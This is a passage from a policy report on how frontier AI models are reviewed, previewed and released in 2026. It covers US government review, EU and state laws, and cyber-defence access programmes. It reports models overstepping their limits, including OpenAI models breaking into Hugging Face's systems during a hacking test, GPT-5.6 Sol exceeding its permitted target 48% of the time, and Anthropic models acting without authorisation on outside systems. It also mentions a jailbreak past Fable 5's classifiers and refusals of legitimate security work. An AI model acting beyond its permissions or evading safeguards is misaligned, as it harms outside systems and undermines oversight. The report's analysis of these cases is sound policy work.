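A planner who relied on the wrong reading would announce a public launch 13 days too early. Other testers can use the extra time. An outside evaluator that also started on day 3 could take the 20 business days considered appropriate for most tests under the European code of practice and finish on day 31, before any partner had the model.

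The order doesn't specify whether the period restarts when the developer replaces the checkpoint. If the developer replaced it on day 12 and the government wanted another 30 days, partners would get the model on day 42 and the public on day 55. The order also doesn't specify whether a cloud provider counts as a trusted partner when it receives the weights to prepare for launch. If so, the provider's engineers can't start work on the final model until the review ends. A developer should get written answers to both questions before it agrees on a date with its cloud providers.

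### GPT-5.6, before there was a framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details, and OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before they had finished. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to a few government-approved partners. Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. Two weeks earlier, a government export-control order had led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

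The request probably wasn't a complete surprise. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that the White House knew about the new model's capabilities (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the preview to about 20 partners, each of whom the government had approved individually. Some approved customers could use GPT-5.6 through Bedrock before it became generally available. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

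This arrangement gave the government more control than the order describes. The order lets developers "collaborate" with the government in choosing partners for early access, but it doesn't provide for officials to approve each customer or decide how long the preview lasts. In a memo to staff, reported by The Information and quoted by Axios, Sam Altman wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work with the government and the industry on something more sustainable.

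On the day the preview opened, OpenAI executives told reporters that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* concluded that cooperating with the government on a launch no longer seemed very voluntary. OpenAI could legally have refused under the order, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* quoted an official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had just seen the government use export controls against its closest rival, so it had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

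Altman said "many changes" followed the discussions with officials, which is some evidence that the delay was useful for safety. But neither OpenAI nor the government has published a dated list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell which of them depended on the 13 days. The preview also gave the partners a head start over their competitors.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. An official explained why the government wouldn't publish the framework: "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark and its threshold, but not for the framework.

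The White House went through the document with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents, based on people briefed on the meetings:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national-security risk.
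- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
- Models under review are kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review instead of a single office.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. The review then can't start until late in the schedule, when it competes with other work that needs the final version. If the access limits apply to the developer's own staff, they could interfere with red-teaming and internal use. Cloud engineers may need the same files to prepare for launch.

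The definition hasn't become much clearer since. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) summarised it as the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". In September, companies were still unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models. They couldn't easily check the text because the White House hadn't let people at the August meeting scan or photograph it, so they had to rely largely on memory.

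Other developers know even less. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation were left uninformed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that those companies had to decide whether to volunteer for a review without knowing its terms. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported criticism that Washington could be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

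Being excluded may not hurt smaller companies much at first. Many of their models are too weak to be covered, and a developer outside the framework can launch without waiting 30 days. But when such a company builds its first covered model, it will have to learn the procedure, while its larger rivals already know which officials to call and what they usually ask for.

In September, groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. They warned in a letter, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), that a lack of accountability "would likely lead to a loss of public trust". CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators had already asked the administration for information that a developer planning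 a launch also needs: which agencies and officials decide on model releases and customer access, and whether the administration would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States.

### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was testing unreleased models well before the order. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

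The May agreements let CAISI assess models' capabilities and security risks before deployment, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers also give it versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

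The order gives CAISI no decision-making power. It requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered. CAISI can therefore find a serious flaw and report it to the developer, but it can't delay the launch.

The framework could give federal testers much more time than before. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for one week, and the order allows up to four times as long. The extra time is most useful if CAISI's staff can also test the risks that the hacking benchmark leaves out. The Congressional Research Service warns that even a full review may be too short to find some risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing funds and that sensitive information about models stored in government systems could attract attackers.

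### American testers before British ones

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make developers share their models. In September 2026, UK AISI's access came to depend on the US government as well.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, according to a Cabinet Office statement in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But Anthropic didn't give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing of one of its models. Anthropic made the model available only to some US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

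On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

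*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The withdrawal did not give AISI a right to early access.

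Letting one government test first leaves less time for the second, though there is a reasonable argument for it. Fewer copies of the unreleased model are exposed to theft, and agencies that learn of a new kind of attack may need a few days to protect their own networks. In the schedule with a full 30-day review, AISI could have 43 days before general release if it started alongside the US agencies. If it had to wait for them to finish, it would have 13 days, all after trusted partners had received the model. If a developer skipped the partner preview, AISI might have no time at all.

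The loss would matter even if the American tests were excellent, because different teams often find different flaws. Giving both institutes access at the same time, under the same security rules, would probably serve the American aim nearly as well. If US agencies need the first few days to themselves, they could ask for only those days instead of exclusive access until their review ends.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

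The administration has since moved beyond requesting access to particular models and towards asking more of developers in general. On 29 September, Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The commitments are voluntary and include independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

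A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October with a 120-day timetable (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems, the task force told AI companies that they had an obligation to report and fix such security incidents, but didn't specify a penalty for failing to do so (Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

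On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

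These deadlines apply to companies, so they don't directly set a launch date, but they may still affect the quality of testing. An auditor who can inspect a company's records could check whether staff finished the tests described in a system card, and whether managers moved the launch forward after seeing a bad result. However, developers will choose and presumably pay these auditors, and four weeks is little time to find a qualified firm and agree on access to confidential records. A developer could easily meet the December deadline with a contract that gives the auditor little power.

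### What developers must report, and by when

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the three laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, which can be well before launch. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

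Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. A signatory prepares a safety and security report on the model and normally gives it to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the full report may arrive after launch, too late to influence the release.

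The Code also calls for tests by independent outside evaluators. A signatory can skip these tests if it has already assessed a similarly safe model, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The first exception could apply to many point updates.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, and they must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and states how far outside evaluators took part, though SB 53 doesn't require developers to use them.

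New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents.

| Rule | Due by release | Deadline for incidents | Can officials stop a release? |
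|---|---|---|---|
| US order (voluntary) | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | None in the order | Not under the order |
| EU AI Act and Code | Notice to the Commission, tests, and normally the full model report | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | No |
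| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework and transparency report | 72 hours | No |

A limited preview can trigger these duties before the general launch. Under SB 53, a model is deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for paying customers would probably count as deployment, but giving METR a version to test would not. The safest way to comply is to publish a system card for each stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. A developer planning a preview for European customers should likewise assume that its EU report is due when the preview opens.

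### A duty to publish doesn't stop a launch

A developer can meet a publication deadline and still leave very little time for testing. If it accurately states in its system card that an outside evaluator had three days and reached no conclusion, it has disclosed the weakness in its evidence, and SB 53 allows it to release the model the same day it publishes the card. Complying takes a few days of writing, which most large developers already allow for.

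Publishing a safety framework can still affect a release indirectly. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that promises certain tests and then skips them to meet a launch date is therefore taking a legal risk, although it decides for itself which tests to promise.

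The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for the largest companies. Anthropic's sales through cloud platforms brought in that much about every 34 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. At Anthropic's revenue rate in that half-year, the maximum would be almost $1 billion, enough to affect a decision about a launch date.

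The Commission also comes closest to having the power to block a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But it doesn't review every model before launch, and investigations take time, so a developer can put a model on the market before the Commission has decided whether to act. The Code tells signatories to proceed only if they themselves judge the model's risks acceptable.

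The US government showed with Fable 5 that it can force a model off the market through export controls, even though its order on frontier models disclaims any power to license them. This is the government's least predictable power for planners because it has no published test to pass and no fixed time limit.

The laws also leave a gap before release. According to Axios, state laws don't cover the Hugging Face break-in during OpenAI's testing. The White House framework had no procedure for telling the public about such incidents. The October demand for reports fills part of this gap, but reports to the government may remain secret, so a cloud customer could start using a model without knowing that it had caused serious trouble in testing.

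### Whether a fixed review is worth the delay

A developer can plan for a 30-day review more easily than for a request that arrives just before launch. It can book evaluators for the same period, tell cloud providers the earliest possible release date and hold announcements until the review ends. Like a shared testing standard, a common review period also makes waiting less of a disadvantage for each developer.

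This second advantage depends on everyone taking part. A rival that refused could gain up to 30 days, almost half the recent average time between OpenAI's flagship releases. Developers of open models don't wait at all. Congress could make the review compulsory, and the Congressional Research Service lists mandatory testing among the options for Congress. A compulsory system would need a clear public definition of a covered model, so that no company has to guess whether it is breaking the law.

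The delay also has drawbacks for safety. Defenders can use a model that is good at finding software flaws to fix their own systems, and each week of review postpones that work. Early access for trusted partners is meant to solve this problem, but it gives the chosen organisations an advantage. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* recounts a CNBC report that the government now has to approve the partners in Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. A hospital that isn't on the list has to defend itself without the model, and without public criteria it can't find out why it was left off.

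*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think-tank RUSI, warns more broadly that treating access to AI as a national-security matter takes the decision out of open politics. The dispute over AISI supports this concern. A few officials changed the access of an allied government's testers and reversed the change within weeks, and the public learned of both decisions from newspapers.

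The government is justified in keeping its hacking benchmark secret, because if it were published, developers could train their models on it and attackers might learn which skills matter most. But the government could publish the length of the review, the office a developer should contact, the rules for replacing a checkpoint and the criteria for choosing partners. This would help companies plan and would reveal little to an attacker.

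The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two proposals that would keep the benchmark classified. Under the order, the NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government would notice a technical mistake. One proposal is therefore for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and specialist staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

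The centres depend on money from the agencies that sponsor them, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the Pentagon. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. The centres could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark between launches instead of repeating the work for each model. They would then have to act quickly only when a developer or an agency disputed a result.

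Its second proposal is for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does, in consultation with the NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). A regional electricity company, for example, could then see whether it qualified and apply before the next model was ready. This would be cheap and would make unfair treatment easier to challenge. Cloud providers could also prepare access for eligible customers during the 30 days instead of waiting for a list of names at the end.

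## Giving selected customers access first

A developer may give a few customers early access to a model to learn how well it does their work, to watch for unsafe behaviour while few people are exposed to it, or to let defenders fix their software before attackers get a similar model. A preview that suits one purpose can be nearly useless for another. The requirements below are rough estimates.

| Purpose | Users | Monitoring | Time |
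|---|---|---|---|
| Product feedback | Dozens to a few hundred varied businesses | Surveys, bug reports and failed tasks | A few weeks |
| Safety learning | Enough to produce hundreds of thousands of conversations | Automated review of nearly all use, with staff to investigate | Days to months, depending on traffic |
| Head start for defenders | Organisations whose software many people depend on | Strict identity checks and full logs, because safeguards are looser | Months, to allow for patching |

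Developers need to observe many conversations to learn about a model's safety because serious misbehaviour is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing a misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer has to observe about 300,000 of them. If each partner has 500 conversations a day, 200 partners produce that many in three days, while 20 partners take a month. The GPT-5.6 preview that the US government requested had about 20 partners for 13 days, which at this rate would give a 73% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If monitoring catches only one case in three, the developer needs three times as many conversations for the same chance.

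OpenAI gave nearly 200 partners early access to GPT-5.5 and collected their product feedback on real use cases before releasing the model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

### From Project Glasswing to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic used early access mainly to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go only to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists AWS, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*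 (2026).

Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it still hadn't built the safeguards that a general release would need, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Seven days later, it launched Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

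The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong but imprecise. They sent most biology and chemistry questions, along with some legitimate security work, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Even so, a planner reading the June statements would conclude that Anthropic did not decide whether the safeguards were ready until very close to launch.

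Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on the same day as Fable 5. Mythos 5 is the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology safeguards lifted and the cyber ones still in place. Offering different versions let Anthropic sell the model widely without ending the defenders' advantage, but only as long as users could not bypass Fable 5's classifiers.

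### How much time defenders need

The first weeks of Glasswing showed that fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. In its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

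Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported across all severities. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write the patches.

Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average probably leaves out flaws that were still waiting for a patch, so the true average is probably higher. Customers then need time to install the patch. The software industry normally waits 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. Fable 5 launched only 63 days after Glasswing, so without its classifiers it would have ended the head start too soon for many projects.

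Anthropic can't control when its rivals catch up, either. On 2 June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By the end of that month, OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6, its rival to Mythos.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic public-relations move. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, though it could let an independent reviewer check its totals. 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated serious were checked, mostly by outside security firms. The checks confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. This is good evidence that Mythos found real flaws, but it doesn't show whether other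 models could have found them too.

### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme on 3 September, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Daybreak gives approved defenders models that refuse fewer security tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

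Astra's first users did not get its full hacking abilities. The launch version would review code and write patches, but it refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen these limits for Daybreak users over the following weeks, by which time ordinary subscribers would already have the model. Glasswing partners, by contrast, had a powerful version of their model two months before the public had any version. Daybreak users had to wait for the version of Astra that would help them most, so they had little head start, and their advantage was that the model would do more for them than for ordinary subscribers.

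The first stage was also very short. A day after launch, OpenAI's head of Codex wrote that the rollout had reached ChatGPT Plus subscribers, according to Notebookcheck. One day is enough to check that the servers and monitors work under real demand, but not to learn much about rare behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra added 20% to the computing needed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). The monitoring let the company keep learning after the first day, but by then a fault could affect many more people.

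Even the short wait annoyed paying customers. Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, and OpenAI promised paying users one reset of their usage limits for each day they waited. The resets were fair to customers, but they made every extra day of the first stage more expensive for OpenAI. A developer that wants to learn from a preview should avoid promising general access within days. It could instead open the next stage after reaching a set result, such as a week of monitoring without an unexplained serious incident.

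### Who gets in

By the time Fable 5 launched, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to about 200. The new organisations came from over 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

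Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before it got the model. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. It verifies their identity, monitors their use and has them attest that their work is authorised. From 1 September, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys.

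Anthropic has since moved towards taking applications as well. On 6 October it launched a version of its Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access, and it is moving Glasswing members into one of them. An application process can help the developer find capable defenders it has never heard of, but it also lets impostors try to gain access.

The cloud providers AWS, Google and Microsoft use the restricted models to secure their own systems, where a flaw could expose many businesses. All three also sold Mythos Preview to participants, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the free credits ended. They therefore had to deny other customers a model that they had a financial reason to sell. Google also got early access to a competitor's strongest model.

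After Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposed scoring how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, a developer and its cloud providers could agree before a preview which scores would delay general release.

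### What a preview can test

Customers give a model work that laboratory testers can't easily imitate. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Some faults appear only at that scale, or only when a model uses a company's own tools and permissions. A preview can also reveal problems outside the model. A hacking benchmark could have shown that Mythos Preview was good at finding flaws, but not that software maintainers wouldn't be able to keep up with its reports.

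A developer can learn a good deal about how a model will behave in ordinary chat without a preview. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its rules. It estimated that Sol would break the harassment rules in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates typically differed from that model's real record by a factor of 1.2. But the method replaces only the last reply, so it can't show what people will ask a stronger model or what an agent will do to a company's live systems, and a preview is most useful for answering those questions.

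A preview is a poor test of safeguards against misuse because the developer picks users it trusts. Suppose 1 in 1,000 ordinary accounts belongs to someone who would attack the safeguards. A random group of 200 accounts would have only an 18% chance of including at least one such person, and vetting makes the chance much smaller. A million ordinary accounts would include about 1,000 such people. Preview users also know that the developer has their names and may review their requests, which may discourage misuse.

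Glasswing also provided little evidence about Fable 5's new classifiers, because the partners worked without them. Anthropic tested the classifiers separately, partly through a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. That is encouraging, but if such a jailbreak took 330 hours to find on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. UK AISI had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

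A developer can fill part of this gap by asking some partners to attack the public version during the preview. If Amazon's researchers had reported their bypass of Fable 5 during a preview, Anthropic could have fixed the flaw before the public launch. The fix blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

### Whether previews have changed models

The clearest case of early users changing a model concerns refusals. In August, many defenders were finding that frontier models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Security researchers had complained to OpenAI about GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI trained its successor to refuse less. On the company's own test of advanced security requests, the difference was large:

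| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

This test measures willingness to answer, not how useful the answers are. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a separate test of finding flaws and writing reports about them. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

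Feedback from approved users tends to favour looser safeguards. They have good reason to complain when a safeguard blocks their work, but much less reason to look for dangerous requests that get through. A developer that adjusts its safeguards mainly in response to customers' complaints will probably make them weaker, so it needs new red-team results before each change.

There is less evidence that a preview has made a model safer. Glasswing gave Anthropic two more months to build safeguards, which may have been its main benefit for Fable 5, but Anthropic doesn't attribute any particular safeguard to partners' reports. OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 are undated, so they don't show whether a preview made that model safer either.

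### Unequal access and commercial favour

Early access can give some companies an advantage over their competitors. A security firm with Mythos can find flaws and build products that a firm without it may be unable to match. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI making a similar objection to the preview the government had requested, that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". OpenAI also keeps its own strongest security tools from people it hasn't approved, through its Daybreak programme.

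One reply is that outsiders benefit from the repairs. A hospital that uses Firefox gets Mozilla's patches without having access to Mythos. Developers can also share a model's results without sharing the model. Since 21 August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike can use the company's restricted models to serve customers, who don't get direct access.

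This is a sensible compromise, but a list of flaws is useful to attackers too. Unless the service checks who owns the code, someone could upload widely used open-source software and learn where to attack it.

Developers have also offered financial support. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to helping essential services, including through subsidised access, training and technical support. These programmes should help hospitals and water companies, but they do little for a small security firm whose larger competitor got the model months earlier.

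Developers may also favour their business partners. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and were among Glasswing's launch partners. Both would belong on any sensible list of companies to protect, so their inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, which makes those choices harder to judge. Withholding the names may protect the partners, since attackers could use a list to choose targets. But Axios points out that selective access also lets developers earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

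A developer could reduce some of this suspicion by publishing its selection criteria and the number of applicants it rejects. It could also let someone else choose the customers. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to run work like Glasswing.

### When a preview becomes the release

A preview can also put a model into real use before outsiders know how well the developer has tested it. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved customers on 10 August and promised a system card "at a later date". OpenAI had already tested the model's hacking ability and rated it below the highest level in its framework, but the first customers had only a summary of those results.

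Developers can reply that a preview has few users, all of whom they know and can monitor. This is a good argument about the risk of misuse, provided that the partners keep the model secure. A headline on the news site VKTR refers to a report that an unauthorised group accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch. That is weak evidence, but every added partner gives thieves another way to reach the model.

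Giving selected customers access first protects less against harm that a model causes by itself than against deliberate misuse. An agent can delete a company's data without a hostile user, and preview customers often have looser safeguards and give the model access to important systems. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol ran without its production safeguards and, 48% of the time, went beyond the target it had permission to attack. A developer should therefore finish testing whether a model stays within its permissions before the first outside customer gets it. It can continue testing the safeguards against malicious users during the preview, as long as it hasn't already promised a public release date.

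## Delaying, cancelling or withdrawing a model

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI delayed one flagship model and cancelled another, and Anthropic had to withdraw one of its own three days after launch. These cases are the best public evidence of how companies decide to hold back a model and what they lose by doing so.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer's leadership decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Google DeepMind's framework leaves it to internal review bodies. Outside evaluators and cloud providers have no vote, though a provider can refuse to sell the model on its cloud. OpenAI's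 rules may have changed since, because the company was rewriting its framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders have to judge whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That phrase sets no threshold, so two executives could disagree about the same results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, describes the evidence in some detail but doesn't name the person who approved the launch.

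If a developer delays a launch, it loses some new sales and cloud providers' machines may sit idle, but this usually does less damage than withdrawing the model after launch. By then, customers may have built the model into their software, and a withdrawal can stop their work within hours.

How much a delay hurts a company also depends on what else it has planned. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) points out that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Those promises don't show how many customers left. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. This mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

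### The Hugging Face breach and the delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was running an internal hacking benchmark. MacRumors (2026) reported that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week later, and it has since deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026).

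OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. Based on later testing, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). If that is right, Sol's customers were using a safer system than the one OpenAI was testing, and the main failures were in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its own tests.

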